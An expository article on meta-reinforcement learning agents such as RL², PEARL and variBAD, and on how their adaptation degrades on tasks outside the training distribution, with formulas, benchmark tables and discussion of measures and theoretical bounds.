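# Meta-reinforcement-learning agents on tasks outside their training distribution

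## What does a meta-RL agent learn, and what counts as a task outside its training?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward, that scores the step. Over many repetitions, training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. This is slow, and it usually starts from scratch with each new problem. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) reported that the best Atari agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, close to 40 days of nonstop play, while a human tester had mastered a game after two hours.

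Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is meant to close that gap by training one agent on many related problems. The agent learns a way of finding solutions more than any particular solution, so it improves within a handful of attempts at a new problem of the same kind. According to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), this training needs far more data than usual, and the resulting learning procedure is fitted to the training problems, so it may work less well on others.

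### Tasks, trials and the objective

A task is an environment with its own rewards and dynamics. Formally, it is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $M=(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P,P_0,R,\gamma,T)$. Here $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal A$ are the sets of states and actions, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $R$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $T$ is the length of an episode. The return of an episode $\tau$ is its discounted sum of rewards, $G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t$. A policy maps what the agent has observed to probabilities over actions.

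A meta-RL agent trains on tasks drawn from a probability distribution $p(M)$, called the training distribution. The tasks usually share states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or starting states. In a standard example, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah must hold a target speed. Each target speed is a separate task, and the agent must infer the target from its rewards.

It does so over a trial, a run of $H$ consecutive episodes in one task. Between episodes the robot goes back to the start, but the agent keeps what it has learned. Adaptation is improvement within a trial, at test time, from the agent's own experience of the task. Beck and colleagues write the aim of training as an average over tasks and over trials. With the episodes numbered from 1 to $H$, it reads

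$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{h=K+1}^{H} G(\tau_h)\;\Big|\;\theta, M\right]\right].$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$, which in practice are the weights of a neural network. $K$ is the number of free episodes at the start of the trial, in which the agent can explore without its return counting. With $K=0$, the agent has to collect reward from its first step. A larger $K$ lets it take more risks while exploring.

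The outer average in this formula is only over tasks drawn from $p(M)$. A task with zero probability under $p$ contributes nothing to $\mathcal J$, so two agents with the same $\mathcal J$ may behave quite differently on that task, and training provides no signal for choosing between them.

A meta-RL agent can see the state but not which task it is in, so the problem is partially observable. Beck and colleagues use the theory of such problems to classify agents. An optimal policy can depend on the entire history of the trial or on a summary that keeps everything relevant, such as the posterior distribution over tasks, which gives the probability of each task given the experience so far. Memory-based agents use the history, while inference-based agents estimate the posterior or something close to it. Under this objective, the ideal for both is the Bayes-optimal policy, which starts from the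 training distribution as its prior and explores only as far as exploring raises the expected return.

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, illustrate this with a five-by-five grid and a hidden goal that can be anywhere except around the starting corner. Each episode lasts 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically until it finds the goal, and from the second episode it walks straight there. A cruder method, posterior sampling, guesses a cell, takes the shortest route to it, and guesses again if it is wrong. On the way, it revisits cells it has already ruled out, and it needs about six episodes to do as well.

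### RL², PEARL and variBAD

RL² (short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning") is the simplest memory-based agent. Its policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

1. The training program draws a task from $p(M)$ and sets the hidden state to its initial value.
2. At each step the network receives the current state together with the previous action, the previous reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
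3. It computes a new hidden state, $h_t=f_\theta(s_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1},d_{t-1},h_{t-1})$, where $d$ is the flag, and from $h_t$ the probabilities of the next action.
4. When an episode ends, the environment starts again but the hidden state carries over.
5. When the trial ends, the program discards the hidden state, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts $\theta$ so as to raise the total discounted reward of whole trials.

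At test time, the only change is that the weights are no longer updated. All adaptation then takes place in the hidden state, so the network must receive the reward as an input. If it received only states, it could not distinguish two tasks that look alike but reward different things. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the method as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the activations. Beck and colleagues add that any history-dependent policy can replace the recurrent network. Transformer agents are one such policy. They take the trial so far as context and use attention where RL² uses a hidden state.

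A meta-RL agent may fall short because of its outer training, even when its architecture is adequate. Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown odds. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method close to optimal for such problems, and 249.6 for random choice. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, it reached the Gittins score. The network could therefore represent the better algorithm, but reward-driven training had failed to find it.

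PEARL pulls apart two jobs that RL² leaves to one network: working out what the task is, and acting well in it. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, give the agent an encoder that turns experience into a distribution over a task latent $z$, a vector in which the agent encodes what it believes about the current task. Each recorded transition $c_n$ (state, action, reward, next state) yields one Gaussian factor, and the encoder multiplies them:

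$$q_\phi(z\mid c_{1:N})\;\propto\;\prod_{n=1}^{N}\Psi_\phi(z\mid c_n).$$

The result is a product, so it does not depend on the order of its factors. The agent then uses posterior sampling with a learned posterior. At the start of a trial it has no experience, so it draws $z$ from the prior, a standard Gaussian. It acts for a whole episode as though that $z$ were correct, then adds the episode to its record, recomputes the posterior and draws again.

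The encoder's weights $\phi$ come from minimising

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\mathcal L_{\text{critic}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The critic is a network that predicts how much return an action will bring, given the state and $z$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{critic}}$ is its prediction error. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Weighted by $\beta$, it penalizes the encoder for the information $z$ carries about the experience, so that $z$ keeps only information that helps the critic enough to outweigh the penalty. Rakelly and colleagues included the term to limit overfitting to the training tasks. When they replaced the posterior with a single best estimate, the agent could no longer solve a navigation problem in which reward appears only near the goal, because it had no varied guesses to guide its exploration.

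VariBAD updates its belief at every step rather than once an episode. A recurrent encoder takes in the trial so far, $\tau_{:t}$, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over a task latent $m$. The policy receives both numbers for each dimension of $m$, where PEARL's policy receives one sample, so variBAD can act differently when it is unsure. The belief gets its training signal from a decoder, a network that must predict every state and reward of the trial from $m$ and the actions, including those still to come. For each step $t$, training raises

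$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t=\mathbb E_{q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\omega(\tau_{:L}\mid m)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big),$$

where $p_\omega$ is the decoder and $L$ the number of steps in the trial. The expectation is high when the decoder predicts well. The KL term here compares the belief with the belief one step earlier, and so penalises changes that the new evidence doesn't justify.

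The formal objective adds these terms to the expected return. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues found that they could leave the encoder out of the reward-driven updates, so it learns only from prediction. The decoder is not used at test time. They also note that variBAD without the decoder and its loss reduces to RL². RL² does not require an explicit belief, though its objective favours a hidden state that carries much the same information.

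The difference in timing showed on simulated locomotion tasks, where only variBAD and RL² adapted within a single episode, while PEARL began to perform well from the third. None of these agents changes its weights at test time, unlike gradient-based agents such as MAML, which learn a good starting point for further training and then continue to train on the new task. Beck and colleagues note that, under specific conditions, MAML can learn any task this way, including tasks outside the training distribution, a fallback that RL² lacks.

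Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, are interested in these agents because they are deliberately built to learn a learning algorithm. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimization for when training produces a model that itself runs an optimization process. They judged that RL² and similar work came closer to this than any other machine learning research at the time. They were careful to attribute the claim that RL² learns an inner RL algorithm to the RL² researchers, since improvement over a trial does not show that an agent meets their definition of an optimizer, which must search internally among options for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. They worry that a model could remain competent in a new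 setting but pursue the wrong goal, like an agent trained in mazes with red doors that later heads for anything red. A return score cannot single out this failure, because it also falls when an agent becomes incompetent.

### How far a test task lies from training

An out-of-distribution (OOD) task is a test task to which the training distribution gives no probability. With a continuous parameter such as speed, every single value has probability zero, so a task counts as OOD if its value lies where training draws cannot fall. Suppose a running robot trains on target speeds between 0 and 2 metres per second, excluding the band from 0.9 to 1.1. The test conditions below are ordered roughly from nearest to farthest from the training tasks.

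| Test condition | Example for the running robot | OOD? |
|---|---|---|
| New draw from the training distribution | 1.5 m/s, a speed that training happened not to draw | No |
| Interpolation: a value left out of training but lying between trained values | 1.0 m/s | Yes |
| Extrapolation: a value beyond the outer limits of the trained range | 3 m/s | Yes |
| Changed dynamics | 1.5 m/s on a slippery floor, after training on one kind of floor | Yes |
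| Held-out family | Jumping a hurdle, after training on running alone | Yes |

A task family is a set of tasks that differ only in parameters, such as running at different speeds or opening a drawer placed at different positions. A family is held out if training included none of its tasks. Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, includes a test on held-out families.

A task's place in the table depends on what varied during training. Rakelly and colleagues trained on 40 two-legged walkers with randomised physical parameters and tested on 10 others. The test walkers had new physics, but they count as new draws because the same random process generated all 50.

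The order is also only a rough one. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate five parts of the interaction that can change: the starting states, the observations, the dynamics, the rewards, and the way hardware or software carries out the policy. A new target speed alters the rewards and a slippery floor alters the dynamics, and no common scale says how much friction equals one metre per second. A slightly slippery floor may well cost an agent less than a target speed of 10. In their own experiments, with three ordinary RL algorithms in a grid world, the ranking of the algorithms varied with the part that had changed. They conclude that a claim of robustness should name the changes behind it. (They count learning through a hidden state, as in RL², as genuine adaptation, although the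 weights stay fixed.)

That advice applies to the phrase "unseen tasks", which many meta-RL papers use only for new draws from the training distribution. Rakelly and colleagues say that PEARL adapts to unseen tasks, and in their half-cheetah test the agent trained on 100 target speeds and was tested on 30 others from the same distribution. In their navigation test, the 100 training goals and the 100 test goals were random points on the same semicircle. Zintgraf and colleagues also drew their test tasks at random from the training distribution. Some popular tests include no new tasks at all. When the half-cheetah must run forwards or backwards, for example, there are only two tasks, and the agent has trained on both. High scores on such tests are good evidence that the agent can quickly identify a task of a familiar kind, but they are not evidence about the lower four rows of the table.

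### Three measures that need to stay apart

Once a test does leave the training distribution, one number rarely settles what happened. Write $R_h(q)$ for the agent's average return in episode $h$ of a trial, over tasks from a distribution $q$. Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution and $H$ the last episode. Then

$$\text{generalisation gap}=R_H(p)-R_H(q),$$

$$\text{oracle gap}=R_H^{\text{oracle}}(q)-R_H(q),$$

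$$\text{adaptation gain}=R_H(q)-R_1(q).$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test scores. The oracle gap is the difference between the agent's test score and that of an oracle, a reference agent also trained on the test tasks, whose score shows what is attainable. The adaptation gain is the improvement from the first episode of a trial to the last.

The test score and the generalisation gap do not distinguish an agent that adapts to a test task from one that doesn't. Suppose two agents each reach 900 on training tasks and 500 on test tasks, a generalisation gap of 400. The first agent's test tasks are harder than its training tasks, and an oracle gets only 550 on them. The agent starts its test trials at 100, so it gains 400 from experience and ends close to the best attainable score. On the second agent's test tasks, an oracle gets 900, and the agent scores 500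 in every episode. It has learned nothing from the test task, and 500 is what its default behaviour scores there.

Both measures have weaknesses. An oracle's score is not a strict upper limit. Zintgraf and colleagues used an oracle that received the true task description, and PEARL still scored slightly above it, probably because the two used different underlying RL algorithms. A fair oracle should use the same algorithm as the agent. The adaptation gain misses whatever an agent learns during its first episode, which may be nearly everything for variBAD and RL². It also favors PEARL, which starts its first episode with a guess made before it has any data from the task. Gains are therefore safest to compare within one agent, between its training tasks and its test tasks. Even then, a gain may be small because the agent failed to identify the task, or because it identified the task correctly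 but could not perform it.

The RL² experiments include an early example of testing outside the training distribution. Duan and colleagues trained an agent to find a target in five-by-five mazes from a first-person view, with two episodes per maze. They then tested it in new five-by-five mazes and in nine-by-nine mazes, with up to five episodes in each maze and four times as many steps allowed in the larger ones.

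| | Small mazes (new draws) | Large mazes (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, episode 1 | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Success rate, episode 5 | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Steps to target, episode 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| Steps to target, episode 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| Steps to target, episode 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |
| Mazes where episode 2 took no longer than episode 1 | 91.7% | 71.4% |

The agent's success rate hardly fell in large mazes. It took more than three times as many steps to reach the target, but most of that increase could be due to the size of the maze. The change within a trial is more informative. From the first episode to the second, the path shortened by about 25% in small mazes and 16% in large ones. By the fifth episode, the reduction had fallen to 16% in small mazes and 6% in large ones. So the agent still found the target in large mazes, but made less use of having found it before. These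 figures come from the best of several training runs and count only successful episodes, so they probably show the method at its most favourable. Duan and colleagues suspected that the agent had not learned to act optimally in large mazes, but they did not report results for an oracle trained on nine-by-nine mazes, which would have tested this.

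## Why does an agent that adapts well in training fail on a new task?

In the larger mazes, the RL² agent still found its target but gained less from having found it before. It is unclear from this result whether the agent had trouble working out the task or acting on it. Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, attribute poor results on out-of-distribution tasks to both problems. The agent may encode the new task wrongly because it never learned in training how to interpret such experience. Even if it encodes the task well, it may act badly because its policy never trained on that encoding.

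Suppose a running robot was trained at target speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second and must now run at 3. If the encoder fails, it might output the latent for 2 metres per second, and the robot would run steadily at that speed. If the policy fails, the encoder might correctly output a latent beyond the one for 2, but the robot would stumble because training never adjusted its actions for that input. A better encoder would help only in the first case.

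Inferring the task and acting on it are harder to separate in RL², where one network does both and one reward signal trains it. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar division for agents that learn from recorded data: a shift in the context can make task inference unreliable, a shift in the policy can make learning unstable, and out-of-distribution tasks aggravate both. The policy shift in that setting depends partly on how the data was collected, so the two divisions only partly match.

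### A grid with 18 familiar goals

Lee and Chung built a small test that makes this failure easy to follow, using variBAD's hidden-goal grid enlarged to seven by seven cells. In training, the goal is always in one of 18 cells, some near the start and the others along the outer edge. In testing, it is in one of 27 cells between those two groups. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that reaches the goal or stays on it, and −0.1 for every other step. Each trial has four episodes of 30 steps.

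These rules fix the scale of the scores. An agent that knows the goal is $d$ steps away pays 0.1 for each of the first $d-1$ steps and then collects 1 per step until the end, which gives

$$(31-d)-0.1\,(d-1)=31.1-1.1\,d .$$

An agent's return is 24.5 if the goal is six steps away and −3 if it never finds the goal. It has enough time to find the goal, since Lee and Chung chose an episode length that lets an agent visit every cell in two episodes but not in one.

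Now take an ideal agent that has learned the training distribution exactly. Let $b_t(g)$ be the probability it assigns to cell $g$ being the goal after $t$ steps. When it enters cell $x$ and receives reward $r$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(g)=\frac{P(r\mid g,x)\,b_t(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(r\mid g',x)\,b_t(g')}.$$

At the start, each training cell has probability 1/18 and each test cell has probability 0. If the agent enters a training cell and gets −0.1, that cell's probability drops to 0 and the other training cells share what it had. After the agent has found $k$ training cells empty, each remaining one has probability $1/(18-k)$. A test cell stays at 0 because each update multiplies its current probability by some factor.

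Once the 18th cell turns out to be empty, the denominator is 0 and the rule is undefined. This happens sooner if the agent steps onto a test goal by luck. It receives a reward of 1 in a cell where every goal it considers possible would have given −0.1, so the denominator is again 0 and the rule doesn't produce a belief that the goal is there.

Giving the 27 test cells a combined 1% of the prior probability would fix this. After the agent had found 17 training cells empty, without visiting any test cells, the last training cell would hold about 85% of the probability and the test cells together 15%. If the last training cell were empty too, each test cell would have a probability of 1/27. The agent would still search the training cells first, but it would then have a reason to search the test cells.

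A neural network still outputs an action when it runs out of familiar cells to search, but nothing in training has shaped that action. Lee and Chung argue that the best such an agent can do at first is to search the training cells. It could then move on to cells it has not visited, but they think an agent trained only on the 18 goals is unlikely to encode its experience accurately enough to do this efficiently.

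Lee and Chung's results, shown as learning curves averaged over eight training runs, support this. By the fourth episode, RL² and variBAD both reached optimal scores on the training goals, but variBAD failed on most of the test goals. RL² had a high test return early in training, but it fell as training continued. Lee and Chung attribute the decline to overfitting. A plausible explanation is that the optimal route for the training goals misses most of the test goals, while a half-trained agent wanders across cells that an efficient one has learned to skip. Their agent, LDM, which also trains on imaginary tasks made by mixing real ones, reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average.

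The oracles trained on all 45 goals, including those in the middle cells. This gives an oracle a first-episode advantage that no ordinary agent could match, because it can search the middle before it walks to the outer edge. On the training goals, this search makes its first-episode score lower than that of agents trained without goals in the middle. The advantage should have disappeared by the fourth episode, because any agent that had searched the whole grid would have found the goal and could collect the same $31.1-1.1d$ as the oracle. The remaining shortfall of RL² and variBAD is therefore a failure to adapt, since prior knowledge of the test goals no longer explains it.

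### Does the hidden state work like a belief?

The argument from Bayes' rule applies to RL² only if its hidden state plays a role similar to that of $b_t$. Alver and Precup (2021) tested this in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* by building a second agent, RL¹, whose hidden state is reset between episodes so that it carries nothing over. From the second episode on, they gave RL¹ the task's identity. If RL² carries only a belief about the task across episodes, the two agents should perform alike.

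Both agents adapted to the tasks they were given. In a bandit problem with two arms, only one of which ever paid, they picked an arm at random on the first of ten pulls and the paying arm on the other nine, for an average total of 9.5. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, they searched in the first episode and walked straight to the goal in the second, averaging 15.5 steps.

This is good evidence that knowing the task is enough to reproduce RL²'s behavior on these problems. It is weaker evidence about what the hidden state contains, because Alver and Precup compared behavior and did not decode a belief from the network. Each environment also had only two tasks, and the agents trained and tested on the same two, so they had little worth remembering between episodes besides which task they were in.

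If the account is right, it explains why adaptation depends so heavily on the training distribution. To update a belief correctly, an agent needs a model of how each possible task produces states and rewards, and RL² has only the model that training built into its weights. Alver and Precup use this to explain why, in a 2018 result from Houthooft and colleagues, an RL² agent trained to walk a simulated ant forwards could not walk it backwards. Walking backwards was not among its training tasks, so they would not expect the agent to form the right belief. This is their interpretation, and they did not run a new test of it. The agent could also have formed the right belief but failed because its policy had never learned to walk backwards.

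### How inference-based agents encode new tasks

In inference-based agents, the task latent is a separate vector that researchers can inspect. In variBAD, the encoder learns to put into the latent whatever helps the decoder make its predictions. Lee and Chung found that on the grid, a decoder trained on the 18 goals predicted zero reward for every test cell they tried, whatever the latent was. No training task had given a reward in those cells, so the decoder could predict correctly during training from the cell alone. If the decoder doesn't use information about goals in the middle of the grid, training doesn't push the encoder to supply it.

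The decoder in variBAD's original grid code has one output for each training goal, so it has none for a test goal. Lee and Chung replaced these outputs with a single general one and randomly hid the decoder's cell input during training, which forced the decoder to rely on the latent. The decoder then predicted reward at some of the test cells, and the agent began its trials with a nonzero prior there. So the encoding failure comes partly from a shortcut that the training tasks permit, and isn't an unavoidable result of having only 18 goals.

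Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, compared the latents of several agents on a harder problem, in which a four-legged robot called the ant must reach a hidden point. Training goals were either less than 1 unit or between 2.5 and 3 units from the start. Test goals were 1.75 units away, in four directions. They projected each agent's latents onto a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep points close together if they are close in the original space.

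PEARL's latents barely separated even the training tasks. VariBAD, LDM and CCM (a relative of PEARL that trains latents from different tasks to lie apart) separated the training tasks well, but their latents for the test tasks scattered or did not line up with the direction of the goal. For these three agents, the trouble on new tasks began with the encoding, before the policy acted. Kim and colleagues' proposed agent produced latents that did line up with the goal direction.

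Such plots are limited evidence. A t-SNE plot doesn't preserve distances in general, and apparent scatter may depend on its settings. The plots also come from researchers comparing their own method with its rivals. For LDM, Lee and Chung found a conflicting result. They plotted its latents on the same ant problem, with test goals at 1.5 and 2 units, and the latents for those goals fell between those of the training tasks, about where one would hope. Neither group measured how well one could recover a goal's position from the latent, which would have been more informative than either plot.

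Lee and Chung conclude that their encoder, trained with part of its decoder's input hidden, extends to test tasks, while a policy trained only on real tasks does not. If their plots are right, this is evidence of the policy failure. They suggest, plausibly, that the difference arises because the decoder learns by predicting one reward at a time, which is much simpler than learning a policy from the return over many steps. They also found that PEARL scored poorly on new ant directions and new half-cheetah speeds even after gathering experience of the task, and attributed this to a policy unprepared for unfamiliar latents. But PEARL's latents looked poor in the plots by Kim and colleagues, so a bad encoding could also explain that result.

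### What further training on the test task repairs

If the fault lies in what the weights learned, changing the weights should be able to repair it. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tried this in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Researchers call a learning algorithm consistent if, with unlimited data, it finds the right solution to any task. MAML counts as consistent, but RL² and variBAD do not, because nothing guarantees that what they learned to do in a trial suits an arbitrary task. To find out whether consistency matters with finite data, Xiong and colleagues tested each agent on OOD tasks as designed, and then again while an ordinary RL algorithm kept updating all its weights on the test task.

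Their measure compares the agent with a fresh copy of the same network:

$$c=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the return of the meta-trained agent after adaptation, $R_{\text{untrained}}$ is the return of a network with random weights, and $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return of that network after training on the test task alone. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as the network trained on the test task, and a score of 0 means it did no better than random weights.

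In the navigation tasks, the agent starts at the center of a circle and must reach a goal on its edge. Xiong and colleagues divided the edge into four quarters, trained the agent on goals in one quarter and tested it on goals in the others. For the half-cheetah, they divided target speeds from −3 to 3 into bands, where negative speeds mean running backwards, then trained it on one band and tested it on the others. The table gives averages over all pairs of training and test sets in which the test tasks were out of distribution.

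| Test | RL², fixed weights | RL², further training | variBAD, fixed weights | variBAD, further training | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, rewarded by distance to the goal | −0.49 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Navigation, rewarded only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah, other target speeds | 0.00 | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Half-cheetah, from a target speed to running as far as possible | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
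| From half-cheetah to ant, and the reverse | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

With fixed weights, RL² and variBAD barely adapted. The negative scores in the first row come from a task where the reward is the negative distance to the goal, so the agent can tell at every step whether it is getting closer. An agent that stayed at the center would be 1 unit from any goal. One that always ran to the middle of its training quarter would be about 1.4 units from a goal in a neighboring quarter and 2 units from a goal on the far side. If the untrained network stays near the center and the specialist gets close to the goal quickly, the second agent's average score would be about −0.6. RL² scored −0.49, as one would expect from an agent that mostly heads for its old goals and disregards the evidence that they are wrong.

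Further training raised every score, and variBAD then matched or beat MAML in four of the five rows. So the networks could represent good behavior on these tasks. But on the simpler navigation task, the further training took up to 2 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 100 steps, whereas RL² and variBAD normally adapt in a few episodes. It was also usually slower than training a new network on that task, so what the agents had learned in meta-training slowed their learning.

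Earlier training sometimes helped. On the half-cheetah, Xiong and colleagues found that training an already trained agent further tended to beat starting fresh when the test speed was closer to the training speed than to zero. For example, an agent trained at speeds around 1.5 had a head start at 2.5, but one trained around −1.5 had none at 1.5.

Xiong and colleagues also continued meta-training on a range of the new tasks before testing on others from the same range, which meant the test tasks were no longer out of distribution. On the simpler navigation task, scores relative to agents meta-trained on the new range from scratch rose to 0.84 for RL² and 0.99 for variBAD. They suggest that a wider mix of tasks kept the encoder from fitting a single one.

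None of this separates the two failures, because further training updated the encoder and policy together. It would have been more informative to freeze the encoder and train only the policy on the test task. If the agent then learned to tell several new goals apart, its encoder must already have been distinguishing them.

The second row of the table shows a different problem. When reward appears only near the goal, an agent that never goes there learns nothing from experience, however well its encoder or policy could use the information. MAML scored 0.00 because it explored only in its trained direction and received no reward. VariBAD did somewhat better with further training because updates to its other components changed its behavior enough to send it the right way occasionally. Xiong and colleagues recognize that this was luck and don't expect it to work reliably.

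A deployed agent would also need a way to determine when to start such training. When Xiong and colleagues updated the weights continuously, performance on familiar tasks sometimes dipped.

### What the theoretical bounds cover

It would be useful to know in advance how much an agent will lose as test tasks move away from training. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, proves an upper limit on the generalisation gap. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $n$ training tasks $M_1,\dots,M_n$, the average return on the training tasks exceeds that on the test distribution by at most

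$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{n}}\,\right].$$

$D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the KL divergence between the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. So the middle term grows if the learned parameters $\theta$ depend heavily on the particular tasks the agent trained on, and more training tasks can reduce it. The last term measures how much information the parameters $\phi_i$ of each adapted policy contain about that policy's own task, and it does not vanish even with unlimited training tasks. The factor in front makes the whole expression larger for tasks with long horizons. It is 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

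Liu also splits the divergence into parts for the starting states, the dynamics and the rewards, to show which kind of change is loosening the bound. Earlier bounds of this type combined all three.

For OOD tasks, however, the limit is usually infinite. If $P$ covers the 18 training cells of the grid and $Q$ covers the 27 test cells, then $Q$ gives zero probability to every task that $P$ can produce, and $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite. If an agent trains on speeds from 0 to 2, the divergence is infinite whether the test speed is 2.1 or 20. Liu acknowledges that the divergence can be unbounded and derives another result that avoids it, but that result assumes the test tasks are a subset of the training tasks.

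Where the distributions do overlap, the bound is informative only when $D$ is small. Rewards between 0 and 1 already limit the gap to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the first term alone exceeds this limit once $D$ is above one half. For example, suppose training speeds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and test speeds follow the same distribution with its mean raised by $\delta$. Then $D=\delta^2/2\sigma^2$, and the first term is $(\delta/\sigma)/(1-\gamma)$. This term grows linearly with $\delta$, so the bound is uninformative for shifts of one standard deviation or more.

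That line is only an upper bound on the gap, so how steeply an agent's return falls has to be measured. The true gap can vary in any way below the line. An agent might lose no return up to some speed and then fail above it, and the gap can even be negative if the test tasks are easier. On the grid, LDM and variBAD had the same real training goals and the same test goals, so $D$ was the same for both, yet LDM reached 19 of the 27 goals and variBAD missed most of them.

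*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that is closer to the two-part account, with a separate term for the value lost through imperfect task inference. The size of that term depends on the assumption that the latent predicts dynamics and rewards almost as well as knowing the true task would, and this assumption may not hold on an out-of-distribution task.

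### When two kinds of failure get the same score

Two agents on the grid could each score −3 in all four episodes of a test trial for different reasons. One has stopped learning and walks the same route every time. The other checks the 18 training cells one by one, remembering across episodes which ones it has checked. When the trial ends, it is either still searching or has run out of cells and has no learned way to continue. The two agents have identical return, success rate, adaptation gain and oracle gap. The second can still learn, but it lacks the belief that the goal could be outside the training cells. This is close to the worry of Hubinger and colleagues that an agent may stay competent while pursuing the wrong objective, although here the agent has the right objective and looks for the goal in the wrong places.

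Researchers can tell these agents apart by their paths. In Lee and Chung's example of a test goal in the grid, LDM searches the training cells first, then the cells between them, and from the second episode it walks straight to the goal. A one-episode test would have made LDM look much worse than it is. Xiong and colleagues trained variBAD on goals to the left, with reward only near the goal, and plotted its paths. When the goal was on the right, it followed a fixed path to the left and explored nowhere else. That looks more like an agent that isn't using the evidence, but even this is uncertain, because once an agent has ruled out every goal it knows of, nothing in its training favors a new path over the old one.

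The most useful measurement would be how often an agent returns to places it has already found empty while places familiar from training remain unsearched. Some of these returns are unavoidable on the grid because every episode starts from the same corner. Beyond that minimum, a high count would suggest that the agent has stopped learning, and a low count would suggest that it is still searching for a goal from its training.

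## How steeply does performance fall when goals and speeds leave the trained range?

Changing only the reward is the mildest way to take an agent outside its training distribution. The robot's body and the floor's friction stay the same, so each action has the same physical effect. Lee and Chung argued that a half-cheetah that has learned to run at 3 metres per second has not in effect trained on a target of 1.75, even though it passes through that speed whenever it speeds up to 3, because it has never received the rewards for the slower target or learned to hold that speed for a whole episode.

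Their reply applies to targets between trained ones. Targets beyond the trained range may also require physical skills the robot never acquired. For example, a robot trained on target speeds up to 3.5 never needs to run at 5. On this reasoning, performance should fall more in extrapolation than in interpolation, but the size of the difference has to be measured in experiments.

### Locomotion with a gap in the trained range

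Lee and Chung removed the middle of the training range in three standard locomotion problems. Kim and colleagues reused all three with the same ranges and added a version of the ant problem with only two training directions.

| Problem | Training tasks | Test tasks | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, target speed | 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 | Interpolation |
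| Ant, goal position | Less than 1, or 2.5 to 3, from the start | 1.75 from the start, in four directions | Interpolation |
| Ant, four trained directions | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | Interpolation |
| Ant, two trained directions | 0°, 90° | 45°, 135°, 315° | Interpolation at 45°, extrapolation at the other two |

In Lee and Chung's tests, each episode lasts 200 steps. RL² and variBAD get two episodes per task and PEARL gets three, and the score is the return from the last episode.

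These returns are hard to interpret without reference points. In the half-cheetah problem, the main part of the reward at each step is the negative of the gap between the robot's speed and its target. We can estimate what some simple behaviors would earn at the five test speeds if we ignore the smaller reward terms and the time the robot takes to speed up.

| Behavior | Average error | Return over 200 steps |
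|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1.75 | −350 |
| Always runs at 3.25 | 1.50 | −300 |
| Runs at the trained speed closest to the target | 0.65 | −130 |
| Always runs at 1.75 | 0.60 | −120 |
| Matches the target | 0 | 0 |

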